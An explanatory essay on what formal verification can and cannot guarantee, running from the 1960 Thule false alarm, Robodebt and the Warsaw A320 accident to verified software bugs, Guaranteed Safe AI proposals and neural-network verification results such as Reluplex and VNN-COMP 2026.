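On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted it, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The station was actually detecting its own radar signals reflected off the moon, which had risen.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, thinks a proof of the warning system's software would not have prevented the alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of the specification, and the software could have met that specification.

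Smith separates the relationship between a program and the model its designers had in mind from the relationship between that model and the world. A proof covers only the first. It shows that a program and a specification agree, so he wanted computer scientists to call such results proofs of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification can be wrong too. Smith imagines a program for factoring numbers, with the specification "given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C". A program that always returns 1 and C meets this specification, so for 14 it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 rules that out, but then no answer is correct for 7, so the specification also needs a clause about primes.

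Traffic, unlike factoring, has no settled definition that the programmer can eventually reach. Smith mentions traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal and may not respond to a bicycle. He also saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross-traffic got a green light, because the system allowed too little time for such a slow vehicle.

People make a system harder to model, which gives designers a reason to leave them out of it. But people prevented the disaster at Thule. Smith saw this as a dilemma, because operators can also make things worse, as they did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

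Smith wrote that verification had reached programs of at most several hundred lines. Engineers have since verified far longer ones, such as seL4 and the software of Line 14, but his argument about models doesn't depend on the size of the program. He concluded that a proof is "at best added insurance" and cannot replace experience of the system in use. A simulation cannot replace that experience either, because it may also leave out something that matters, such as the moon.

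### Fetzer and the physical machine

Fetzer's objection would apply even if the designers had thought of everything. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program that runs on a machine and causes things to happen. People can prove theorems about algorithms, but they can learn what a running program will cause only from experience. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

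Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because verification had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the journal for publishing it. Fetzer answered by distinguishing conclusive "absolute" verification, which doesn't apply to physical systems, from the inconclusive "relative" verification that does.

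Fetzer was arguing against a claim actually made by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program by deduction from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted this passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989 but, as a reader pointed out, left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words were ambiguous. If "environment" means the physical surroundings of a real computer, Fetzer is right that deduction alone isn't enough. If it means a mathematical description of those surroundings, Hoare is right, but his result is only as useful as the description is accurate.

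Barwise saw verification as applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand proves something about idealised beams and relies on real beams being similar enough. Three of Fetzer's other critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, made the same point about computer chips. A physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it represents, but they thought the difference was too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. They argued that anyone who disagreed would have to reject mathematical physics as well.

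The two sides were closer than they appear in the letters. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against him, later wrote that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes and connects to Smith's paper, she also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

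Fetzer's argument shows that a proof can't guarantee that a physical system will work. That is true of bridges too, and it gives no reason to think that verified software is worse than tested software. Smith's argument is more useful because it is stronger in some cases than in others, and Barwise explains why. People design computers and understand them well, so their models of computers tend to be good, but their models of a computer's users and surroundings are much worse. Barwise blames many faults in released programs on situations that nobody anticipated.

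### A wrong rule: Robodebt

The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally specified and what people need. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose is "entirely separate" from whether a program meets it. He thinks that for most software, whether the specification suits its purpose depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can't settle it.

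The specification for Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, conflicted with the law. The government used the scheme to find people it had overpaid in welfare. Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

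Suppose a benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (these figures are invented). A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income and receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total. Her income over the year averages $750 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only $175, or $2,275 over 13 fortnights, so the calculation gives her a debt of $4,225 even though she owes nothing.

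In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on such averaging was unlawful. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful claims at more than A$1.7 billion, against about 433,000 people. A valid proof that the software calculated every average correctly would not have helped any of them.

Trying to prove that the method met a different specification might have helped. If someone had formalised the benefits law and tried to prove that averaging always gives the same debt as the law, the proof would have failed, and a solver could have produced a counterexample much like the woman above. But the officials would first have had to ask whether their method matched the law, and they didn't need a solver for that. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, according to the Royal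 Commission's 2023 report on the scheme.

Robodebt also shows the limits of logical responsibility. A clear derivation would have included the premise "you earned $750 in this fortnight", and the woman could have seen that it was false. But to get the debt cancelled, she would still have needed an official willing to listen and, often, payslips several years old.

### A missing situation: Warsaw, 1993

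A rule can be sensible and still fail in a situation it wasn't written for. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft detected whether it had landed.

An airliner slows down on the runway in three main ways. Ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings, remove lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers or reversers that deployed in flight could cause a crash, so the A320 kept them locked until its sensors detected a landing:

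| Device | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, or the wheels on both are turning at more than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears are turning above a set fraction of a reference speed |

Each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. Warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, but the wind had shifted and was now a tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft was still moving fast enough for its wings to carry much of its weight, and the left gear didn't register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

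During those nine seconds the pilots tried to brake and nothing happened. They could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The runway was covered in water, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after the other two devices. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One pilot and one passenger died, and 68 people survived.

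The aircraft covered 755 metres during the delay. The investigators estimated that it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop at its average rate of braking. The figures suggest that the delay mattered a great deal, but they don't prove that earlier braking would have prevented the accident. The aircraft was already slowing a little during those nine seconds, and its brakes would have worked poorly with so little weight on the wheels.

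The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes and that the manual gave too little information about longer landing distances. According to *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a later analysis by Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin found fundamental causal factors that the investigators' report mentioned but did not list as causes.

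The landing logic worked as designed. If engineers had proved that the spoilers never extend unless one of the listed conditions holds, the proof would have remained valid throughout the accident. But the logic must keep the spoilers locked in the air and also make them available almost at once on the ground, and the design guarded against release in the air in a way that could delay it on the ground. A threshold lower than 6,300 kg would have released the spoilers earlier at Warsaw but made it easier to release them by mistake elsewhere.

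An attempt to prove the second requirement could have exposed the problem, but only if the model of landing was realistic enough to include a fast touchdown on one wheel on a wet runway. If the model had assumed that both landing gears always touch down firmly together, the proof would have succeeded despite the fault.

### A fault beneath the proof

Even when the rule is right and the model of the surroundings is good, a proof depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for its conclusion to hold in practice. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three research systems in which several computers cooperate over a network and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results.

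None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network. For example, a proof may assume that a saved record is still there after a restart, but the unverified code that saves it can lose it. Three more bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Because the bugs were concentrated where verified and unverified code met, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16.

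A similar study in 2026 examined lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a first-hand account from April, quotes one of the main theorems: compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

The researcher gave the code to an AI agent, Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude tested it by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. After about 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

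The faulty function sets aside memory for a list of bytes, adding 24 bytes for record-keeping to the number the program asks for. The largest whole number a 64-bit computer normally stores is 2^64 − 1, so larger results wrap around, starting again from zero. If a program asks for 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside about 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into that space. The extra data overwrites whatever is stored next to it, and attackers can often exploit such errors.

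A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault if it gave a vast figure for the size of its compressed data. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and a fix was awaiting approval when the account appeared. Claude also found that such a file could crash lean-zip by making it request more memory than the computer had. This second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers, and nobody had proved anything about that part.

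The compression theorem doesn't cover this attack anyway, because it applies only to files that lean-zip has compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand. The theorem is also quite a weak requirement on its own, since a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it.

Extra proof checkers would not have caught the fault in Lean's runtime either, because they check only whether a proof is valid, and this proof was. People who use Lean only to check mathematics can rely on several kernels, but people who run software written in Lean also depend on its runtime, the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

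Both studies give evidence for the value of proof as well as its limits. Fonseca's team and Claude searched hard and found no faults in the parts that the proofs covered. The unproved parts were also small enough to search. Lean's developers can fix the runtime once for every program that uses the new version.

### Guarantees for AI in the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to what an AI system does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. It also argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence.

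Their approach has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as "according to this model, the chance of an unacceptable effect is below one in 10,000".

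Consider a very simple insulin pump that an AI system controls. Let g be the patient's blood sugar in millimoles per litre and u the dose in units. The world model says that each unit lowers blood sugar by s, and that s is at most 3. The specification says that blood sugar must not fall below 4. The controller may choose any dose that satisfies

u ≤ (g − 4)/3

After the dose, blood sugar is g − s × u. Since s is at most 3, this is at least g − 3u, which is at least 4. The proof holds for any controller that obeys the limit, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

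If g is 10, the largest permitted dose is 2 units, and blood sugar can't fall below 4 in the model. But if exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that s is 4, the same dose lowers her blood sugar to 2, which is dangerously low. The model also assumes that the sensor is accurate and that no earlier dose is still working. Doctors have to check these assumptions by measurement. If they find that s exceeds 3 on one occasion in 10,000, the guarantee becomes a probability, which comes from their data rather than from the proof.

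### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with complete rules, data about the starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI safety have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

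Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says formal guarantees there would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He also expects that a plan to build verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, however, argues that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

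Defenders of formal methods reply that their slow adoption so far is weak evidence about their future use. They argue that AI is making proofs easier to produce, and that proofs are becoming more valuable because society will face much more capable adversaries. This is a good reply to the objection that proofs will always take too much work, but it doesn't answer Dickson, because producing proofs faster doesn't help anyone find out how sensitive a patient is to insulin.

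A safety proof often needs only a cautious bound, not a complete theory. The insulin proof assumes a limit on how far one unit can lower blood sugar, and needs no account of how the body processes sugar. Engineers can similarly bound how long a train takes to stop without modelling its brakes in full detail. An overly cautious bound has drawbacks, since the train runs more slowly or the pump gives too little insulin. But engineers can set the bound from measurements and leave a margin.

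This reply fails where nobody can describe the harm in terms of measurable quantities. An AI system that gives political advice could mislead millions of people, and there is no known equivalent of blood sugar to measure. The same is true of a system that designs new proteins, because its specification would have to define which proteins are harmful, and biologists often discover that only by experiment.

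The bound on real risk also has two parts. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if the world model is adequate, and let δ be the probability that the model is inadequate. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If a verifier proves that ε is one in a billion, but experts think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total bound is still about 1%. Making ε a thousand times smaller would barely change that. Past a certain point, testing the world model is a better use of effort than improving the proof.

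Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a world model and a specification, for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. A grid is a sensible choice because its physics is well understood and its operators already measure the important quantities. Success with a grid would be weak evidence that a gatekeeper could work for an AI system with access to the whole internet.

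### When the list of assumptions is short enough to check

A proof moves doubt from the whole system to a list of assumptions. For two railway signals guarding one set of points, the list might be:

1. "Never both green" is the right requirement.
2. The track equipment detects every train.
3. Each signal shows the colour that the computer commands.
4. Drivers stop at red.
5. The computer runs the program as written.
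6. The proof checker made no mistake.

A signalling engineer can judge the requirement, a technician can test the track equipment, and a second checker can examine the proof. None of them has to consider every possible sequence of trains, because the proof already covers them all.

The length of the list matters because each added assumption can raise the chance that at least one is false. That chance is at most the sum of the chances for each assumption, even if the assumptions are not independent. If each has a 0.1% chance of being false, the total is at most 0.6% for six assumptions but could be as high as 20% for 200.

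The assumptions behind a proof need to be specific enough to test, even if there are only a few. Nobody can test "the surroundings behave normally", but doctors can test "each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 3", and an insulin pump can check for violations by comparing the expected fall with the measured one. When some assumptions fail, the system can respond safely, for example by setting railway signals to red when track equipment stops working. An assumption needs much stronger evidence in advance if its failure would give no warning or leave no time to act.

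The list of assumptions also has to be complete, and no proof can establish that. At Thule, the assumption that nothing in the sky except missiles returns a strong echo would have been easy to check if anyone had written it down. People mostly discover such omissions through accidents, near misses and years of use, which is why Smith's demand for experience in the field still applies to verified systems. Railways have collected this experience for well over a century, in surroundings that their engineers largely control. A home-care robot would meet stairs, pets, medicines and visitors in combinations that its designers had never seen, so even with a valid proof, nobody would have good reason to think the list was complete.

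## Can a neural network itself be proved safe?

The proof about the insulin pump did not depend on how its network worked. Researchers have also tried to prove things about networks themselves. They can try because a trained network is a fixed formula, though it may contain millions of numbers.

### A network as a formula

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Many networks use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

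A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. A verification tool must show that every input in the region gives an output with that property, or find an input that doesn't.

Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for any x between 0 and 2. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. Trying x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives no value of y above 1, but it leaves infinitely many inputs untested.

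Interval arithmetic covers them all by tracking the smallest and largest value that each part of the formula can take:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim. For y to equal 2, x would have to be 2 in ReLU(x) and at most 1 in ReLU(x − 1). Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both units receive the same x.

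The proof succeeds if we split the range at x = 1 and write each unit as an expression in x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is zero, so y = x. When x is between 1 and 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. So y always lies between 0 and 1, and the claim is true. Splitting the range would not be enough with plain intervals, because the upper half still gives ReLU(x) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y stays at 2.

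### Bounds first, then cases

Splitting every unit of a large network into cases would take far too long, so tools first try to do without it. If the input z of a ReLU unit can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tool encloses the unit's output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. Straight lines are easy to add and multiply, so the tool can carry them through the layers to the output. This method is called linear bound propagation.

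In the example, ReLU(x) is just x, because x is never negative. ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1), so y is at most x − α(x − 1), which has a largest value of 2 − α on the range. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the claim, but setting α = 1 lowers the bound to 1 and proves it without splitting.

In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, and even the best slopes may give bounds that are too wide. The tool then turns to branch and bound:

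1. It computes bounds on the output for the whole region.
2. If the bounds satisfy the property, the tool has proved that region.
3. If they don't, it tries to find a real counterexample, and stops if it succeeds.
4. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating one ReLU unit separately as "on" and "off". It then repeats the steps for each half.

If the tool proves the property for every piece, the property holds across the whole region, because the pieces together cover it. Each split also narrows the bounds. Once every unit's setting is fixed within a piece, the network is a linear formula there, and the tool can settle the question exactly.

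### Why some networks will defeat any tool

A network with n units that could each be on or off has up to 2^n combinations of settings, or about 10^90 for 300 units. Branch and bound usually settles huge groups of combinations at once, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that could quickly find a counterexample in any network, or show that there were none, would also quickly solve every SAT problem, which nobody knows how to do.

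Their argument turns a logical formula into a network. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The condition "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. Adding up the results for all the conditions gives a total that equals the number of conditions only if every condition holds. So asking whether the network's output can reach that total is the same as asking whether the formula can be satisfied. (Extra units rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5.)

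NP-completeness describes the worst case, so verifying a particular network may still be practical. SAT is also NP-complete, and railway engineers use SAT solvers successfully.

### Aircraft that must not collide

Katz and colleagues tested their tool, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. An earlier version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and the networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

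Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out bad advice on inputs between the tested ones.

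Reluplex extends a standard method for solving linear constraints. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit into cases only after five repairs. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
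| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

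The counterexample exposed a real difference between the network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, which failed on 35 networks, required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the developers decided that this was acceptable, so the specification was at fault.

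These proofs cover the advice and not the flight. To show that two aircraft will miss each other, someone would also have to model how they move when they follow the advice, and Katz and colleagues left that for later work. (Whether aviation authorities would accept such proofs is a separate question.)

### The 2026 verification competition

Nine years later, ACAS Xu is an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Some of the speed-up comes from better hardware, since all three used graphics processors.

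The competition has grown quickly. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It adjusts the slopes α automatically and uses a related method, β-CROWN, to include the conditions from each split in its bounds.

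α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, by finding either a proof or a counterexample. But 1,080 of the problems concern tiny networks that classify sentences. Without those, the share falls to 91%, and the results vary widely:

| Networks | Weights in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
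| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its type and the size of the input region, as well as on the size of the network. The tool settled every problem about VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but failed on more than a third of the problems about transformers that were about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems had a very small input region, in which only a single pixel could change.

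The percentages don't reliably predict how well a tool would do on an engineer's own network. The CIFAR-100 and transformer sets leave out the easy problems, which lowers the scores. On the other hand, the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 sets, and the entrants voted on which sets would count.

### Who checks the verifier?

Verification tools make mistakes, so the organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer attributes mainly to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one.

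Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct.

The real number of errors may be higher. If one tool wrongly reports a proof, the organisers can normally detect it only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 123. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT solved only 49 of the 200 problems, against 160 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had removed most transformer problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer set may not reveal unsound tools.

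Two sets of problems address this weakness. One consists of logical formulas with known answers, translated into networks much as in the proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, got 14 of that set's 100 problems wrong. The other set contains counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. A better remedy would be for each tool to write out a proof that a small checker could verify, as theorem provers can. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal, and until tools can do it, users have to trust the whole verification tool.

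### What a proof about a picture covers

The ACAS Xu properties have a clear meaning because the network's inputs are quantities such as distance and angle, so "the other aircraft is directly ahead" can be defined as a range of those values. A theorem about recognising pedestrians would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. This means that, for one picture x and a small number ε, the network gives the same label to every picture x′ in which no colour value differs from x by more than ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each one change by up to two steps, which people would hardly notice. An attacker who chooses such changes well can still make an unprotected network mislabel a picture.

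Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be robust. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

| Pictures | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tool ran out of time |
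|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1 step | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Training a network to be robust greatly lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Networks trained only for accuracy label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The wider CIFAR-10 network may be more robust than the narrower one despite its lower certified accuracy, because the tool stopped without a result on 14.3% of the pictures after 1,000 seconds each.

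Certified accuracy is still an average over test pictures with known labels. When a car's camera takes a new picture, a tool could in principle try to prove that small changes to the picture wouldn't alter the network's label. But the proof wouldn't show that the label was right. A network could label a pedestrian as a lamp post in the original picture and in every slightly altered version.

The changes that matter on the road are also different. *Science of Safe AI*, a 2025 report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that practical disturbances come from rain, fog or deliberate changes to the scene. Fog alters nearly every pixel by much more than two steps, but in a pattern that is hard to express as a formula. The report also concludes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on what a picture means.

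One way to describe more realistic changes is to use a second network that generates pictures. In one competition problem, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The designers attached a picture generator to it, so the combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. The proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce within the stated ranges, which is much closer to what an engineer wants to know. But they don't cover puddles or parked trucks if the generator never draws them. The generator is a world model, and someone has to test it against real taxiways.

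### Proofs about real numbers on machines that round

Most verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A common format for numbers in neural networks keeps 24 binary digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the exact answer needs one more digit. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and later subtracts the same number. A tool that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that an input of 1 gives an output of 1, but the computer would output 0.

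Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a supplier could deliberately build one into a network. Smaller rounding errors matter whenever an output lies close to the limit the engineer wants to prove.

Verification tools usually round numbers as well. Katz and colleagues explain that exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower, so Reluplex used rounded numbers, measured the accumulated error from time to time and corrected it if it grew too large. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

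Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

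Engineers can allow for rounding errors by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. If rounding can change the output y by at most 0.001, a proof that y is at most 1.499 in exact arithmetic guarantees that the computed y is at most 1.5. They must also prove that 0.001 is the most rounding can change y on the machine that will run the network. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

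### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the weights, so it works on much larger image networks. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label.

The reason this gives a guarantee is that two similar pictures look almost the same once both are covered in noise. If one label wins by a wide margin around the original picture, it must also win around any picture close enough to it. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has probability p, which is more than one half. Then no disturbance smaller than

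R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.84, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and R is about 0.5.

The system estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three puts p at 99.7% or more with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.4. With 100,000 matching copies, R rises only to about 2.0. Each answer needs many runs of the network, which may be too slow for a car. The guarantee covers only the combined vote, so the original network may still be easy to fool.

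Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022 that they reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for disturbances up to 0.5. Later methods may do better. An ordinary ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 colour values, so a disturbance of 0.5 spread evenly would change each value by only about a third of one brightness step. The same disturbance concentrated on a single value could change it by half the scale. The CIFAR-10 figures cover a different set of disturbances, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Like a deterministic proof of robustness, the method shows that a label is stable but does not establish that the label is right.

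### What anyone has proved about language models

Large language models are transformers, the kind of network that α,β-CROWN had so much difficulty verifying at about 70,000 weights. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers and recognised pictures.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 represents text as a list of numbers and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The method is meant to show that small changes to those numbers don't change the predicted token. For changes of up to 0.002, it succeeded on 20 of 50 samples.

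This falls short of a proof in the sense used for ACAS Xu, because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. A factor of 1.5 gave a success rate of 54%, but some of the results were wrong. With a factor of 2, there were no wrong results in tests on 150 different samples across GPT-2 and a smaller model. By the rule of three, this rules out only an error rate above about 2%, and the tests themselves could have missed a counterexample.

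The theorem would also be narrow. Replacing one word usually changes the numbers by much more than 0.002, so the theorem wouldn't cover a rephrased question. And it would cover only one token, while an answer may contain hundreds, each depending on the ones before it.

The competition also tested sentence-classifying networks, for a property closer to a useful one. One network decides whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot, and another handles medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The tool had to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

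Those proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that supplies its input. A new phrasing of the question may produce a point outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point inside the box that no real sentence produces.

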